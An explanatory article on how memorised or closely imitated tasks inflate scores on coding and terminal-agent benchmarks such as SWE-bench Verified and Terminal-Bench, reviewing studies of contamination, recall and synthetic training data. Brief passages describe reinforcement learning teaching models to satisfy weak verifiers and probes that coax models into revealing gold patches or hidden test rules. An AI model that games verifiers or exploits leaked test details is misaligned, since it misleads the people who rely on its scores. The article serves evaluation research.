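# Benchmark Overfitting in Coding and Terminal Agents: How Memorised Tasks Distort Measured Capability

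## What a coding or terminal benchmark measures, and what overfitting means

A coding or terminal benchmark is a fixed set of software tasks, each with an automatic check, that developers use to score AI agents. An agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step. Coding tasks involve repairing or extending a program, while terminal tasks involve completing a job from the command line, such as compiling old software on a modern machine. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes, which readers usually treat as an estimate of how well it would do on other similar work.

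That estimate can be wrong because most of the tasks are public, many with their solutions. The model's training data may have included them, or engineers may have adjusted the software around the model until the agent passed those particular tasks. In both cases the score rises but the agent gets no better at similar work, which is called benchmark overfitting. The term comes from statistics, where a curve that passes through every known data point tends to predict new ones poorly.

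### A task from SWE-bench Verified

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the tasks in *SWE-bench* from the history of open-source projects on GitHub. When a user reports a bug there in an "issue", a developer can answer with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that had been merged, resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and turned at least one test from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, some of them vague or unfairly graded. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers checked 1,699 of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 from those that passed. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models, but OpenAI itself stopped using it with *Why SWE-bench Verified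 no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

One of the 500 tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user called the function `kernS` on the text `"(2*x)/(x-1)"`, and Python stopped with an error because the function used a variable, `kern`, before giving it a value. The agent receives the user's report and the SymPy repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Codebases in the benchmark average 438,000 lines, and the agent has to find the faulty function and submit a patch, a file listing the lines to add and remove.

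The grading software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass. For this task, one of them checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns `2*x/(x-1)`. The pass-to-pass tests passed on the old code and must still pass, so that a patch can't fix the bug by breaking something else they test. A patch that fails any test in either set gets no credit. The tests or other checks that decide whether a task is solved are called the verifier.

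The gold patch is the original human fix. The agent's patch can differ from it but must pass the same tests. Gold patches can be very small. The task `django__django-11099` comes from *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames*, in which Grosse reported that the web framework Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. The cause was a `$` in a text pattern, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The gold patch, which OpenAI reprints, replaces `$` with `\Z` on two lines. A model that has memorised that replacement can solve the task without working out what is wrong.

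The 500 tasks cover a narrow range of work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half come from Django and more than 80% from the five largest projects. The developers who reviewed the tasks estimated that an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at small, well-described repairs to a few famous Python projects, and much weaker evidence of skill at software engineering in general.

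### A task from Terminal-Bench

In Terminal-Bench tasks, the agent changes the state of a machine instead of submitting a patch. Most of the research uses the version with 89 tasks, which Merrill and Shaw released in November 2025 (*Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*), though later versions have followed. *Terminal-Bench Task Design* reproduces a simple example from the original repository, `hello-world`, whose instruction is to create a file called `/app/hello.txt` and write "Hello, world!" in it.

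A task has three more parts besides that instruction. A Dockerfile describes the container, an isolated Linux system that starts in the same state for every attempt. A folder of tests holds the verifier, and a script holds the reference solution, a sequence of commands that completes the task. The agent works in the container until it finishes or runs out of time. According to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, the evaluation software copies in the tests only after the agent has stopped, and the tests then inspect the final state of the system. For `hello-world`, they only need to check that the file exists and read its contents, however the agent created it. The reference solution lets the task's writer confirm that the task is possible and that the verifier accepts a correct answer.

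The 89 tasks are much harder than this. Harbor's official listing, *Terminal-Bench*, includes `build-cython-ext`, where the agent has to compile and install a Python package from source and fix its incompatibilities with version 2 of NumPy, a numerical library. In `build-pov-ray`, the agent has to find, patch and compile an image-rendering program from the early 1990s. Other tasks involve security, data science, system administration or training a machine-learning model. As in SWE-bench, an agent that fails one test fails the whole task.

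These benchmarks have so few tasks that each one noticeably affects the score. A single task is worth 0.2 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and about 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench, so two memorised solutions on Terminal-Bench raise the score by more than two points.

### What the score belongs to

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software that turns that text into action. It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and the logic that decides when to continue or stop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together, and strictly speaking, "agent" means that pair.

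Terminus 2, the reference harness for Terminal-Bench, is a simple example. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam et al., 2026) describes how it works in a loop. The harness shows the model the current terminal output, the model replies in a set format with an analysis, a plan, some commands and a flag for whether the task is complete, and the harness types the commands into the terminal. Other harnesses add file viewers, search tools or automatic retries. The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. OpenAI noted in 2024 that the same GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. But when *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested five harnesses on 100 everyday computer tasks, all five scored between 42.9% and 45.2%.

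The usual score is pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often run the agent several times on each task and average the results. This differs from counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent that solves a task half the time has a pass@1 of 50% on it, but would solve it at least once in three independent tries 87.5% of the time.

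Averaging over repeated attempts removes some of the random variation in a score, but not the variation that comes from which tasks are in the set, and 89 tasks is a small sample. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a separate implementation of the benchmark, ran GPT-5 mini once on every task and reported a score of 31.5% with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Seeds, variants, families and held-out tasks

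Most ways of detecting overfitting compare results on a published task with results on a changed or new one. A seed task is a published task from which researchers make others, or on which someone has tuned a system. A variant is any changed version of a seed task.

The Django username task can serve as a seed for two kinds of variant. A surface perturbation changes the names, wording, layout or form of the code but keeps the same problem. For example, someone could rename the validator classes, reword the bug report and move the code to another file, and the right repair would stay the same. A task family goes further, with members that need the same skill but have different data, conditions and answers. One member might be a check on invoice numbers that lets through stray characters at the start, and another might be a filter that should accept several lines but wrongly stops at the first.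 An agent that understands text patterns can do all of them, but one that has only stored "replace `$` with `\Z`" will get stuck.

A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training and tuning and use only for the final measurement. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), for instance, divides the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, with a similar mix of difficulty in each part. Its system could use only the 36 development tasks to improve its agent. This split prevents the agent's harness from being tuned on the test tasks, but the underlying model, GPT-5.5, may still have seen them in training, since all 89 tasks were public.

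### The overfitting gap

The overfitting gap is the score on published tasks minus the score on new tasks of the same skill and difficulty. A toy model shows how it arises. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent solves by skill, and m the share of the remaining tasks that it solves from memory. Its published score is then

S = p + (1 − p)m

On new tasks memory is no help, so the agent scores p, and the gap is (1 − p)m. Here are two agents with invented numbers:

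| | Skill (p) | Memory (m) | Published score | Score on new tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 1/3 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Agent B | 0.74 | 0 | 74% | 74% | 0 points |

Agent A solves 70 of 100 published tasks by skill and 10 more from memory, while agent B solves 74 by skill alone. A therefore leads by six points on the benchmark but trails by four on new work. A would draw level with B by remembering only about 13% of the tasks it cannot solve by skill (m = 0.13), and anything above that would put it ahead. On a benchmark the size of Terminal-Bench, 13% is about four remembered tasks.

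The formula also shows why a small gap is weak evidence that a model has not memorised tasks. Memorising a task that the agent could solve anyway adds nothing to the score, so the gap shrinks as skill grows. If m is still one third but p is 0.95, the gap is only 1.7 points.

Measuring the gap requires new tasks that match the old ones in difficulty. If the new tasks are five points harder, an agent that has memorised none of the old ones will still show a five-point gap. Both sets must also be large enough to limit sampling error. Suppose a researcher tests agent A once on 89 published tasks and once on 89 new ones, and treats both sets as random samples. The standard error of the difference is about 6.4 points, so a true gap of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 500 tasks in each set, the standard error falls to about 2.7 points, and the same gap is easy to detect.

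### Where the fit can sit

The m in the formula includes everything that helps only on the published tasks. This advantage can come from the model's weights, the harness, or habits that suit the way the benchmark presents its tasks.

Fit in the weights comes from training and stays with the model in any harness. Contamination means that the training data contains benchmark tasks or their solutions. Memorisation means that the model can reproduce details of a task or its solution that were not in the prompt. The two often occur together, but a model may be trained on a task and retain nothing usable. It may also retain the text of a bug report and still fail to repair the bug, so neither contamination nor memorisation necessarily raises the score.

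A harness can be overfitted to the tasks even if the model has never seen them. Suppose an engineer runs an agent on Terminal-Bench, reads through its failures and adds a line about NumPy 2 to the prompt because the agent keeps failing `build-cython-ext`. If the line states a generally useful precaution, the agent has improved, but if it only names the file to edit in that one task, only the score has improved. A different model in the same harness would have the same advantage.

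Habits that suit a benchmark's protocol (how it presents tasks, through file layout, formats, tool output and feedback) are harder to see. Most SWE-bench Verified repairs are short, so an agent that always makes one small edit and stops would suit that benchmark but not a job that needs a redesign. Such a habit may come from the model's weights or the harness, and it does not involve memory of any particular task. Because it carries over to new tasks under the same protocol, testing an agent on new tasks will not reveal a score gap from this habit unless the protocol changes too.

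### Who relies on the scores

Buyers use benchmarks to choose between products whose scores are often close. On ShellBench, Ewington-Pitsos found that GPT-6 Astra led with 62.5%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated cost per attempt. On a set of 100 tasks, a 1.1-point gap is roughly one task. Ewington-Pitsos designated only part of ShellBench for public release, but on a fully public benchmark of that size, a model could gain the whole lead by remembering one solution, and a customer might pay about six times as much per attempt because of it.

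AI companies also use the scores in safety decisions. In 2024 OpenAI counted SWE-bench among several measurements for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software engineering alone is closer to acting autonomously. Inflated scores can make a safety team more cautious, but they can also direct that caution at the wrong agent. A team that relied on the published scores in the toy example would watch agent A more closely, even though agent B can do more. And someone deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to repair security flaws without supervision could be misled by agent A's extra ten points into trusting it with work it cannot do.

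## Benchmark tasks memorised in a model's weights

Memorisation can raise a model's benchmark score only if the training data contained the task or its fix, the model can recall some of it, and that recall lets the model pass a task it would otherwise fail. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, and much of the argument over memorised benchmarks comes from treating proof of one as proof of another. Training data almost certainly included SWE-bench tasks or their fixes. How much models can recall varies widely between models and tasks. The effect on scores is the hardest to measure, and recent estimates are mostly small, except on tasks whose tests check something the agent was never told.

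### From a public repository to the training data

The Django username bug could have entered a model's training data by several routes. The bug report, the pull request and the new tests are all on public web pages. Later copies of Django contain the corrected file, and SWE-bench provides the report, fix and tests in one downloadable record. For new features, release notes also describe in plain words what changed and in which version. Terminal-Bench tasks have less history on the web, but the benchmark's public repository keeps each task's instruction, tests and reference solution in one folder, so a crawler that downloads the folder collects the solution along with the task.

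A model can memorise a fix without seeing it alongside the bug report. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that datasets of code usually hold a recent snapshot of each repository. If developers merged a fix before the snapshot and never removed it, the dataset includes the repaired lines as ordinary code. A model trained on such a snapshot of Django has seen username patterns that end in `\Z`. When the benchmark later presents the old file, the model may simply be more likely to write `\Z`. Wu and colleagues found that The Stack v2, a very large public dataset of code, includes over 85% of the repositories behind six common bug-fixing benchmarks, with more than half of the fixes still in place.

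Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so BenchChecker infers exposure in two steps. To find out whether a model has seen a repository, it picks snippets that recur in that repository but have endings that are rare elsewhere and hard to guess. It gives the model the beginning of each snippet and counts the exact endings that come back. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed on each snippet with probability P₀, the chance of k or more successes in n tries is

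p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) · P₀ⁱ · (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets out of n. With 20 snippets and P₀ = 0.1, six exact endings would come up by chance only about 1% of the time.

BenchChecker then checks whether the fix was still in the repository just before the model's training cutoff. It compares the fix with the code from that time and, if the comparison is inconclusive, runs the task's tests on that code. On three open models with known training data, it separated exposed from unexposed tasks with an AUC of about 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

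This is evidence of exposure only. Wu and colleagues used an indirect method because comparing a model's patch with the gold patch can mislead. A model may work out the same patch from the bug report without having memorised it, or it may remember the idea of the fix and write it differently. Both problems also arise in the studies of recall.

### OpenAI's probe of three models

In February 2026 OpenAI tested directly for recall of SWE-bench Verified tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw details out of the other model. It could reword its questions, change the system prompt, or write the first words of the answer for the other model to continue. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new task-specific information had appeared, from "none"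 to "strong", and GPT-5 could adapt its next attempt. For each strong case, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. OpenAI then manually reviewed the examples it published.

The clearest of these is `django__django-11099`, the username bug. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID and asked for the task text and the gold patch. Gemini got the title slightly wrong, but its patch named both validator classes, replaced `$` with `\Z` in each, and put both changes at the correct line numbers. The ID contains nothing about usernames or text patterns. It does contain the GitHub pull request number, so Gemini may have learned the solution from GitHub rather than from the benchmark, but it had seen the solution either way.

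The other two examples are weaker than OpenAI's descriptions of them. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of `django__django-11451`, which concerns a needless database query when a username is missing. It replied with the condition from the gold patch, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint did not mention passwords, so this looks like recall. OpenAI describes the output as the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition above, rather than below, the lines that look for the username under a custom field name. Placed there, the check would reject users who log in through such a field.

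Claude Opus 4.5 correctly quoted a comment and four lines of code from the Astropy task `astropy__astropy-13236`. GPT-5's question had already mentioned what the gold patch was meant to stop. The patch deletes the quoted lines, so any agent working on the task could read them by opening the file, and having memorised them would have given Opus little advantage.

OpenAI reported that every model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for "certain tasks". It didn't report how many of the 500 tasks this affected, so the finding can't be used to calculate how many points memorisation adds to a score. An agent attempting a task also gets no coaching from a questioner that has the answer, so information that takes 15 adaptive turns to extract may never surface in an ordinary attempt. However, failing to extract information wouldn't prove that it is absent.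 When OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, it found fewer and milder cases and no complete gold patch.

### Telling recall from inference

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recalled material from SWE-bench Verified. They divided each issue into pieces of information and revealed them to a model round by round, from broad to specific. The model began with the task's ID and a few pieces, and never had access to the repository, the tests or the gold patch. After each round, human experts compared its answer with the hidden reference material and looked for task-specific content that the prompt had not yet supplied. They sorted the results into four categories: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols, recall of the repair's logic, and recall of the patch or tests. For every model,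 more than 65% of the 500 tasks (over 325) showed clear evidence of leakage, and for more than 18% (over 90) the model recalled the patch or tests.

The 65% figure probably counts a good deal of inference as recall. In the SymPy bug, for example, the user's report mentions the function `kernS`, and Python's error is about a variable that has no value yet. A model that knows SymPy well could name the file that defines `kernS` and suggest giving the variable a value earlier. An expert might record that as recall of the file and of the repair's logic, even if the model had never seen the fix. The risk of this mistake grows with each round, because the prompt contains more of the report. An answer in the first round, when the model has little besides the ID, is therefore much stronger evidence of memorisation than the same answer in the last round.

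The 18% figure is more convincing because exact lines and test details are harder to deduce, but a model could still deduce very short fixes. Anyone who knows how `$` treats a final line break could arrive at `\Z` unaided. It would help if the experts applied the same procedure to a control group of issues filed after the model's training cutoff. Any "recall" they found there would have to be inference, and they could subtract that rate.

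*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) applies a control of that kind to code. It tests whether models can reproduce hunks, the separate blocks of changed lines in a patch, and compares the results with those for code written in the same repositories after each model's cutoff. Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the benchmark's hunks nearly word for word (interval 15.0–23.4%), and 27 hunks exactly. Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1%, while the GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on the benchmark as on code written after their cutoffs. However, none of the Claude models recalled the benchmark's hunks more often than other old code from those repositories, so they had memorised the projects in general, with no sign that they had memorised the benchmark in particular.

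The most direct way to rule out inference is to look in a model's output for tasks that the prompt doesn't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested base models, which have been pre-trained on large amounts of text but haven't had the later training that produces an assistant. Each model received some solved examples and one test problem, and kept writing after it had answered. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four test problems in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of them.

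An output counted only if it matched the complete problem and its reference solution, apart from differences in case and spacing. ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. A model could not plausibly infer a run of unseen problems in the right order. But HumanEval's problems are short and have been public since 2021, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a model can recall a repair to a large repository.

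An earlier test, in *SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang et al., 2025), asked models to name the file that needed changing without seeing the repository. The score is the share of tasks for which the model named the correct path, so it does not measure whether an agent could then write the repair. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that the models scored up to 76% on the benchmark and up to 53% on files from outside it. The 53% suggests that the 76% is not purely memory, since bug reports often name the faulty module. The 23-point difference is not a clean estimate of memorisation either, because the two maxima may come from different models and Django's layout is more familiar than that of most projects.

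### Looking for memory in finished work

Researchers can also examine the code that agents write without being asked to recall anything. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi et al., 2026) had agents build a complete program from a written specification, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. Each of the 186 tasks comes from a public repository, but software engineers wrote a new specification and new tests with the help of a language model. Long passages that match the original code are therefore likely to come from the model's weights.

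Ding and colleagues measured this with 12-gram containment. They split the agent's code and the original code into tokens (names, symbols and other small units) and listed every run of 12 consecutive tokens in each. If G₁₂ is the collection of runs in the generated code and R₁₂ the collection in the reference code, then

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

A file of 1,011 tokens has 1,000 overlapping 12-token runs, so if 500 of them also occur in the original repository, containment is 50%. The measure is strict because changing one token can break 12 runs. High containment is strong evidence of memorisation. An agent that remembered a whole file but renamed its most common variables would still get a low score, so a low score is only weak evidence against memorisation.

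Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 of the 186 tasks and 75% on 13, with a maximum of 98.4%. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50% on 25 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 on 24, Kimi K3 on four and Claude Sonnet 5 on two. The other eight models never exceeded 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol's maximum was 14.4%, though it solved 61.2% of the tasks. All the models worked from the same specifications, so the specifications can't have required Fable's close matches.

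Song looked at repetition instead. The idea is that a memorised patch should come out the same every time, while a model that works the problem out will vary its answer. He gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine SWE-bench Verified tasks, five times each, in separate sessions with no shared history. The diversity of the five patches is one minus their average pairwise similarity, which combines the structure of the code, matching lines and edit distance. The contamination score is

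CS = 0.5ḡ + 0.3(1 − diversity) + 0.2(1 − σ)

where ḡ is the average similarity to the gold patch and σ is the standard deviation of that similarity across the five attempts. For `django__django-11099`, all five patches were identical and ḡ was 0.911, which gives 0.5 × 0.911 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.956. `django__django-11451` scored a full 1.0. On both tasks Opus produced its patch within about six seconds, without any analysis first, and every patch passed the tests.

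The Astropy task, the third suspected case of memorisation in OpenAI's post, scored only 0.509, and the model's patches for it varied. This is consistent with the weakness of OpenAI's original example, though Song tested a later Claude model than OpenAI did.

Song reports that his score perfectly separates contaminated from genuine tasks, but he assigned the final labels after seeing how the model behaved. He moved the Astropy suspect to the genuine group, and a task he had picked for its faulty tests to the contaminated group. The labels therefore partly reflect the same behaviour that the score measures. Some of the repetition may also have a simpler explanation, because a two-line repair leaves less room for variety than a long one, whether or not the model remembers it. The results for the two Django bugs are persuasive as individual cases, but the study covers only nine tasks and one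 model, so the threshold needs a much larger test.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) found much less sign of memorisation in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks and refactoring tasks, where an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. They compared each passing patch with the gold patch by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of added lines the two share divided by the number of distinct added lines across both. In refactoring, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. In test writing, it was only 0.08 to 0.11 across two models and three harnesses. They concluded that the agents had not copied the gold patches verbatim, but cautioned that this doesn't prove the absence of contamination.

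They describe the refactoring patches as sharing a third to a half of their added lines with the gold patch, which understates the overlap. If two patches of equal length have a Jaccard similarity of J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its lines with the other, or about 68% for Opus and 52% for GPT-5.4. Even this higher overlap isn't good evidence of memorisation, because refactoring often means moving existing code, and two independent developers would move many of the same lines. The low overlap in test writing is more informative about memorisation.

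SWE Atlas and E2E-SWE conflict less than their headline results suggest. In E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 33.3% containment either, and no GPT model reached 23%. The heavy copying came from other Claude models, which Raghavendra and colleagues did not screen. Patch size probably matters too. A SWE Atlas refactoring changes about 30 times as many lines as a typical SWE-bench Verified repair. Opus 4.6 showed no clear sign of copying in those large patches, but it reproduced two tiny Django fixes in every session.

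### How much recall adds to the score

Most of these experiments stop at recall. The table lists what each one can establish.

| Study | Exposure | Recall | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Inferred task by task | Only for snippets of the repository | Comparison with and without flagged tasks |
| OpenAI, 15-turn probe | Yes, for some tasks | Yes, but no rate | Not measured |
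| Chen and colleagues, recall experiment | Yes, for many tasks | Yes, mixed with inference | Not measured |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Yes, for the repositories | Yes, with a control | None detected |
| *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, base models | Yes | Yes | Upper limit only |
| Liang and colleagues | Suggestive | File paths only | Not measured |
| Ding and colleagues | Yes, for some models | Yes | Small and uncertain |
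| Song | Yes, for two tasks | Yes, for two tasks | Not measured |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Not tested | Little sign of it | Not measured |

Ding and colleagues compared the tasks on which containment exceeded 50% with the rest. Fable 5 solved the high-overlap tasks 0.6 percentage points less often, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 solved them more often, by 9.6 and 5.3 points respectively. The high-overlap groups contain only 24 to 30 tasks, so each difference has a standard error of roughly 10 points and all three are compatible with no effect. Even if memory caused all of Opus 5's advantage on these tasks, it would account for about 2.4 tasks, or 1.3 points of its overall score of 67.7%.

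*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* similarly found that no model that had memorised ten or more repositories passed tasks from those repositories measurably more often than other tasks. The paper notes that a difference too small to detect may still exist.

The largest estimates come from Wu and colleagues. When they removed the tasks that BenchChecker had flagged, the top ten leaderboard submissions lost more than 20% of their original solve rate on medium-difficulty tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only about 42 such tasks, which are repairs that reviewers expected to take one to four hours. If BenchChecker flagged half of them, 21 would remain, and a fall in solve rate from 50% to 40% would amount to about two tasks. The remaining tasks may also be harder, since many remain because developers later removed or rewrote the fix, and code that needs repeated rewriting is likely to be difficult.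 The loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, as one would expect if the overfitting gap shrinks as skill rises.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each HumanEval score with every leaked problem marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%. This assumes the model could not have solved any leaked problem by skill, which is surely too harsh for short Python functions. The true effect of leakage could be anywhere from zero to 96 points.

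The effect in E2E-SWE was small, perhaps because its developers checked that every behaviour in the tests either appeared in the specification or followed from a standard convention. A strong agent could therefore work out what to build, and remembering the original program would have helped little. Many tasks in older benchmarks don't have that property.

### When the tests check an unstated detail

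In the earlier example, an agent with skill p = 0.95 and memory m = 1/3 gained only 1.7 points from memory. If the tests instead require a name that appears nowhere in the task, and even an excellent programmer has only a 5% chance of guessing it, memory adds 31.7 points with the same m.

`django__django-14725` is one such task. Its tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 nevertheless mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and said that Django introduced it "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django added it in 4.1. A programmer might guess the name, but the version number suggests that the model had learned about the parameter in training, from Django's release notes or later source code.

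It was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI considered them almost impossible. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best published score over the preceding six months. Some of the 31 may have been lucky guesses, and OpenAI didn't publish how many depended on memory. But a few dozen such tasks are enough to determine the ranking of the leading models.

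In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct, so a mismatch between a task's description and its tests is called a specification-oracle gap. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) identifies a gap when competent developers who know the repository and have read the specification, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix, could reasonably choose differently on a detail that the tests check. That detail is often a name. In the SWE-bench Verified task `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent that writes a correct repair under another name fails as soon as the tests load, while one that has memorised the original pull request can pass.

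SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement in February, has the same weakness. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) described two audits of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. In one, an AI agent compared the instructions with the tests and reference patches, and a human reviewed its findings. In the other, an AI judge examined failed attempts by four combinations of model and harness. Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks. One category of defect, "unstated test requirement", covers tests that require behaviour, names or files that the instructions don't mention. OpenAI has separately estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, for this and other reasons.

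Terminal tasks can have hidden requirements as well. The `music-harmony` task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Its tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't give the ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four ranges from the hidden tests when it was asked to list its instructions and the start of its reasoning was written for it. Across 66 tasks, an AI judge found at least one such hidden rule in 34 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's lists, compared with six for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When the models were solving tasks normally, the counts were nine out of 63 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and one out of 63 for Kimi K3.

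Some of those rules may be good guesses, since music textbooks also give ranges for the four voices. Guessing is a harder way to explain an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker (2026), described in the same paper. They edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept applying the old one. A model inferring sensible requirements from the task should have followed the new instruction. These results show which rules the model stated or followed, but not how many extra tasks it passed because of them.

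When a test requires a name that the task description omits, benchmark developers can add the name to the description or relax the test. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines the first option, in which developers add names, declarations or requirements from the reference solution as hints. An agent that remembers `get_annotation` then has no advantage over one that doesn't, but the hints also show every agent something about how the original developer organised the repair.

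## Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by writing thousands of new tasks in the same form and training the model on them, even if the model never sees the benchmark's own tasks. For Terminal-Bench, this training may make the model better at using a command line, which would help with any command-line job. It may also teach things that help mainly on Terminal-Bench, such as the reply format of the Terminus 2 harness or the kinds of job the benchmark tends to include. Both raise the score, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

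### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In imitation, a strong "teacher" model attempts the tasks, and developers train a weaker model to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and commands. They often keep only the successful attempts. For *Meta-Task* (2026), a teacher made 14,040 attempts at synthetic terminal tasks. Of these, 5,004 passed the tests, and a further quality check left 3,221 for training.

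A weaker model trained on a teacher model's runs picks up the teacher's habits along with its solutions. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini, which often put its reasoning and its tool calls in separate messages. The trained model stopped calling tools altogether. Merging the neighbouring messages made the same runs useful as training data.

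In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times and a verifier scores every attempt. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the attempts that scored above that task's average. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. With pass-or-fail scoring, a model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row (0.9⁸), so some developers give partial credit.

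The model also learns to do whatever the verifier accepts. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model review their synthetic terminal tasks, and it rated 76.4% of the verifiers too weak to require a correct solution. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the tasks scored 59.8% before the repairs and 65.6% after them on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier benchmark related to the main one.

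### How developers make synthetic terminal tasks

Pi and colleagues generated most of their terminal tasks with a language model, in two ways. In seed-based generation, the model rewrites an existing problem from a field such as biology or physics as a terminal job, with input files, a required output location and tests. These seeds are not benchmark tasks. In skill-based generation, the model invents a job that combines three to five skills from a list, for example parsing a network log, building a graph from it and finding the shortest route between two machines. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same methods to train a general-purpose model, and 260,000 of its 490,000 terminal samples were such tasks.

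Pi and colleagues laid out their task files the way Terminal-Bench does, and their teacher model worked in Terminus 2, the harness they later used for testing. Eight of their nine task domains, such as "data querying" and "file operations", are also Terminal-Bench categories. Training Qwen3-32B to imitate the teacher's runs raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%. Because the training set matched the benchmark in layout, harness and subject matter, the result can't show how much of the 24-point gain would remain if any of these changed.

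### Removing overlap with the test set

Developers usually use an n-gram filter to check such datasets for copies of benchmark tasks. The filter removes any training task that shares n consecutive words with the benchmark's instructions. Pi and colleagues set n to 14, *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) used 13, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) used 8.

These filters do catch copies. For *Rufus-Air*, Amazon's published recipe for training a model, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) sampled about 20 eight-word phrases from each benchmark task and dropped any training sample that contained at least half of the phrases sampled from one task. This removed 3,321 samples that matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, all from one public synthetic dataset. A team that used that dataset without a filter would probably have trained on near copies of test tasks.

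Text matches can also be harmless. *Tev* (2026) compared Terminal-Bench tasks with one another and found that every one shared a 13-word run with another task, because the tasks end with the same instruction. None of the paper's 1,170 training tasks shared even an eight-word run with a test task.

A filter that searches for matching runs of words can miss a reworded copy of a benchmark task. For example, a training task could reword Terminal-Bench's `hello-world` as "Put the greeting 'Hello, world!' into a new text file at `/app/hello.txt`". The solution would be identical, but the longest matching run would be two words. *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its filter will not find a paraphrased or translated benchmark item.

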